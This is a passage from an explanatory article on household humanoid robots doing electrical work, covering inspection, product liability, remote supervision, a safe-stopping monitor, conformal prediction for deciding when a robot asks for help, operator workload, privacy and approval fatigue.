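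Once the wall is closed, an inspector can still take off the cover plate, look at the terminals and measure the earth connection. They can't see whether the robot nicked the cable while pulling it past a nail, and a nicked cable may pass an electrical test.

The robot's photographs of each stage would help, but they couldn't replace the inspection, because Washington requires enough access for the inspector to test the wiring. The robot's written log isn't fully independent evidence, because if the robot's vision model mistakes aluminium wire for copper, the log will list copper. The inspector would need the original images, preferably including a few that the robot hadn't selected.

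### When compliant work causes harm

Under Washington's statute, an inspector's approval doesn't release people from liability for harm caused by defects in electrical work they perform, or in electrical equipment they own, control or use. The state accepts no liability for having approved the work or equipment. A householder whose robot leaves a socket in a dangerous condition may therefore be liable to an injured guest, and would then have to seek compensation from the robot's maker.

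The spoiled insulin is different because the work itself may have no defect. Suppose the robot isolates the circuit, finds a brittle cable, stops as instructed and waits until the next day for an electrician. It has followed the installation code, but the insulin is ruined. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. If an electrician had done the same, a court could still consider whether a careful electrician would have asked about the refrigerator.

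The robot's maker would probably face a product liability claim. Washington State law gives manufacturers a complete defence if the harmful feature followed a specific, mandatory government specification for the product's design or warnings. This defence is unlikely to help, because the electrical code specifies the socket, not the robot. A court may also consider compliance with a voluntary standard such as ISO 13482, but such compliance is not a complete defence.

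The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker can escape liability if a legal requirement caused the defect, but meeting the requirements isn't enough. No court seems to have decided a case about a household robot's electrical work.

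### Who watches a home robot

1X's employees supervise NEO remotely for chores it hasn't learned. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before orders opened in October 2025 and reported that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes. 1X said that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could put rooms off limits and blur people in the images.

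Queensland wouldn't accept remote supervision of this kind for an apprentice. The regulator's *Safe working and supervision guide for electrical apprentices*, published by the Electrical Safety Office, requires a supervisor who isn't watching constantly to be available in person, and video calls don't count. Even when an experienced apprentice needs only occasional visits, the supervisor can't rely solely on phones, radios or webcams.

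The guidance concerns people, but a robot's operator has some advantages over someone on a video call, including cameras close to the work and control of the robot's hands. However, the operator can't smell a scorched terminal, or walk over and take a bare wire from the robot if the connection fails.

The householder could supervise the robot, but probably has no training and may not be watching, having bought the robot to be free to do something else. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (2021), Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuum cleaners or lawn mowers and found that stepping in after breakdowns was one of three main themes. In 21 households, they interviewed only the person with primary responsibility for the robots. If a home humanoid also has one main user, its question about switching off the refrigerator may go to someone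 who doesn't know there is insulin inside.

Supervising a robot can also add work. Schneiders and colleagues cite a study in which a robot joined walking groups for people with dementia. It improved the group's mood, but its breakdowns made more work for the therapist. Another study they cite found that a robot mower reduced gardening but increased engineering and electrical tasks.

### Stopping safely

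A supervisor needs a safe way to stop the robot. Engineers often have a humanoid move to a neutral standing position before they cut its power, according to *Knowing Their Limits*, a September 2026 article from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute about research with the engineering company Siemens. In this study, the robot stood with its arms hanging at its sides. Moving into that position can be dangerous if the floor is slippery, people are close or the robot is holding something.

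The researchers simulated many situations to find those in which the robot could reach the neutral position safely. They used the results to build a monitor called PRISM that warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. Siemens demonstrated it on a commercial humanoid just over four feet tall. The article gives no error rate, so it is hard to tell how far an operator could rely on the warnings.

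In the socket job, the robot could drag a live wire out of the box by lowering its arms. The monitor could help by warning the operator before the robot takes hold of the wire, when stopping is still easy. The robot would still need a practised movement for putting the wire somewhere safe.

### Deciding when to ask

If a robot asked for help only when it was uncertain, people would not have to watch it constantly. But a language model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so engineers need a sensible way to use its confidence to decide when the robot should ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google used a statistical method called *conformal prediction* for this.

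In their system, a language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. In one example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The robot acts if only one option is probable enough, and otherwise asks. The method sets the threshold from earlier cases in which people have labelled the right option.

For each of N earlier cases, the score is

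sᵢ = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right option)

A high score therefore means that the model was badly wrong. The engineers choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and put the scores in order from smallest to largest. The cut-off, q, is the score in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose engineers have 19 labelled cases of choosing a breaker and accept an error rate of 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.80, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. Here is what it would do with two breaker panels:

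| Option | Clear labels | Faded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker marked "kitchen sockets" | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Breaker marked "kitchen and dining" | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Breaker marked "appliances" | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| None of these | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Options kept | 1 | 2 |
| Result | Goes ahead | Asks which of two |

If new requests resemble the earlier ones, the options kept will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average. The proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but with a poor model the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

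However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers all requests together, including those where the robot asks. If the robot asks in 60% of cases, nearly all the errors could fall in the other 40%, and a quarter of the decisions it makes alone could be wrong. The guarantee also holds only if the person answers correctly and a 1950s panel resembles the panels in the labelled cases.

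A lower error rate ε requires many more labelled cases. Position k can't be greater than the number of cases N, so N must be at least 1/ε − 1. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer, the method can't rule out any option and the robot has to ask every time. For a breaker, it would be far better to accept some wrong choices and rely on the voltage test to catch them.

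Ren and colleagues reported that, at the chosen level of success, their robots needed 10–24% less help than with the comparison methods. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac had the model look up similar past cases and reason about whether a request was ambiguous before choosing. Combining this with conformal prediction reduced unnecessary questions.

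All of this helps a robot choose among the options it has thought of. If every option is a breaker, no threshold will make the robot ask about the insulin. A written rule that the robot must ask this before cutting any power is more dependable here, because it applies even when the robot is certain.

### How much attention robots need

There is little data on how often people have to step in when robots work in homes. Figure's test in 30 homes gives only an upper limit. Any trial with a safety intervention counted as a failure, and 183 of the 420 trials failed, so people intervened for safety in at most 44% of trials, and possibly far fewer.

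Driverless taxis offer a rough comparison. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the taxi company Cruise, wrote that remote staff were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time. Suppose a home robot needs help 3% of the time, and one operator looks after ten robots whose problems are unrelated. When one robot asks, the chance that at least one of the other nine already needs help is

1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 24%

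The operator would therefore be busy for about one request in four. With four robots, the most workers that a Western Australian supervisor can oversee at once, the figure is about 9%. A robot can wait for help while folding towels but not while holding a bare wire. The operator should probably have no other robots to watch during that part of the job, which would make the socket replacement expensive.

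Remote help also puts the household's privacy at risk. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers labelling images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some of them in online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The people in the test had agreed to data collection. A humanoid sees more of the home than a vacuum cleaner does, including the medicine in the refrigerator. Blurring people in the images gives them some protection, but if a toddler is blurred too heavily, the operator can't keep the robot away from the child. Records detailed enough to help an inspector would also reveal private details about the household.

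### Approval without looking

A robot that asks for approval too often may train its owner to say yes. Hospital software that warns doctors about drug prescriptions has this problem. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these warnings and found that doctors overrode 49–96% of them. Many of the overrides were justified, because the warning didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who sees mostly unimportant warnings can easily dismiss an important one.

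Suppose a robot asks for approval 30 times a day, and one request in 300 is a mistake that the householder should stop. Such a request comes about once every ten days, after about 299 harmless ones. The log will show that a person approved it, which may help the maker in court even though the approval made no one safer.

It would help if the robot asked fewer questions and saved them for steps that it can't easily undo. It could let the householder settle small matters in advance, such as where the towels go. Before switching off the kitchen circuit, the robot could ask "What is in the refrigerator, and does anyone need it kept cold?", which the householder has to go to the kitchen to answer, rather than "May I switch off the kitchen circuit?", which is easy to approve without checking. For the breaker, it could ask the householder to fit the lock and keep the key, which requires going to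 the panel.
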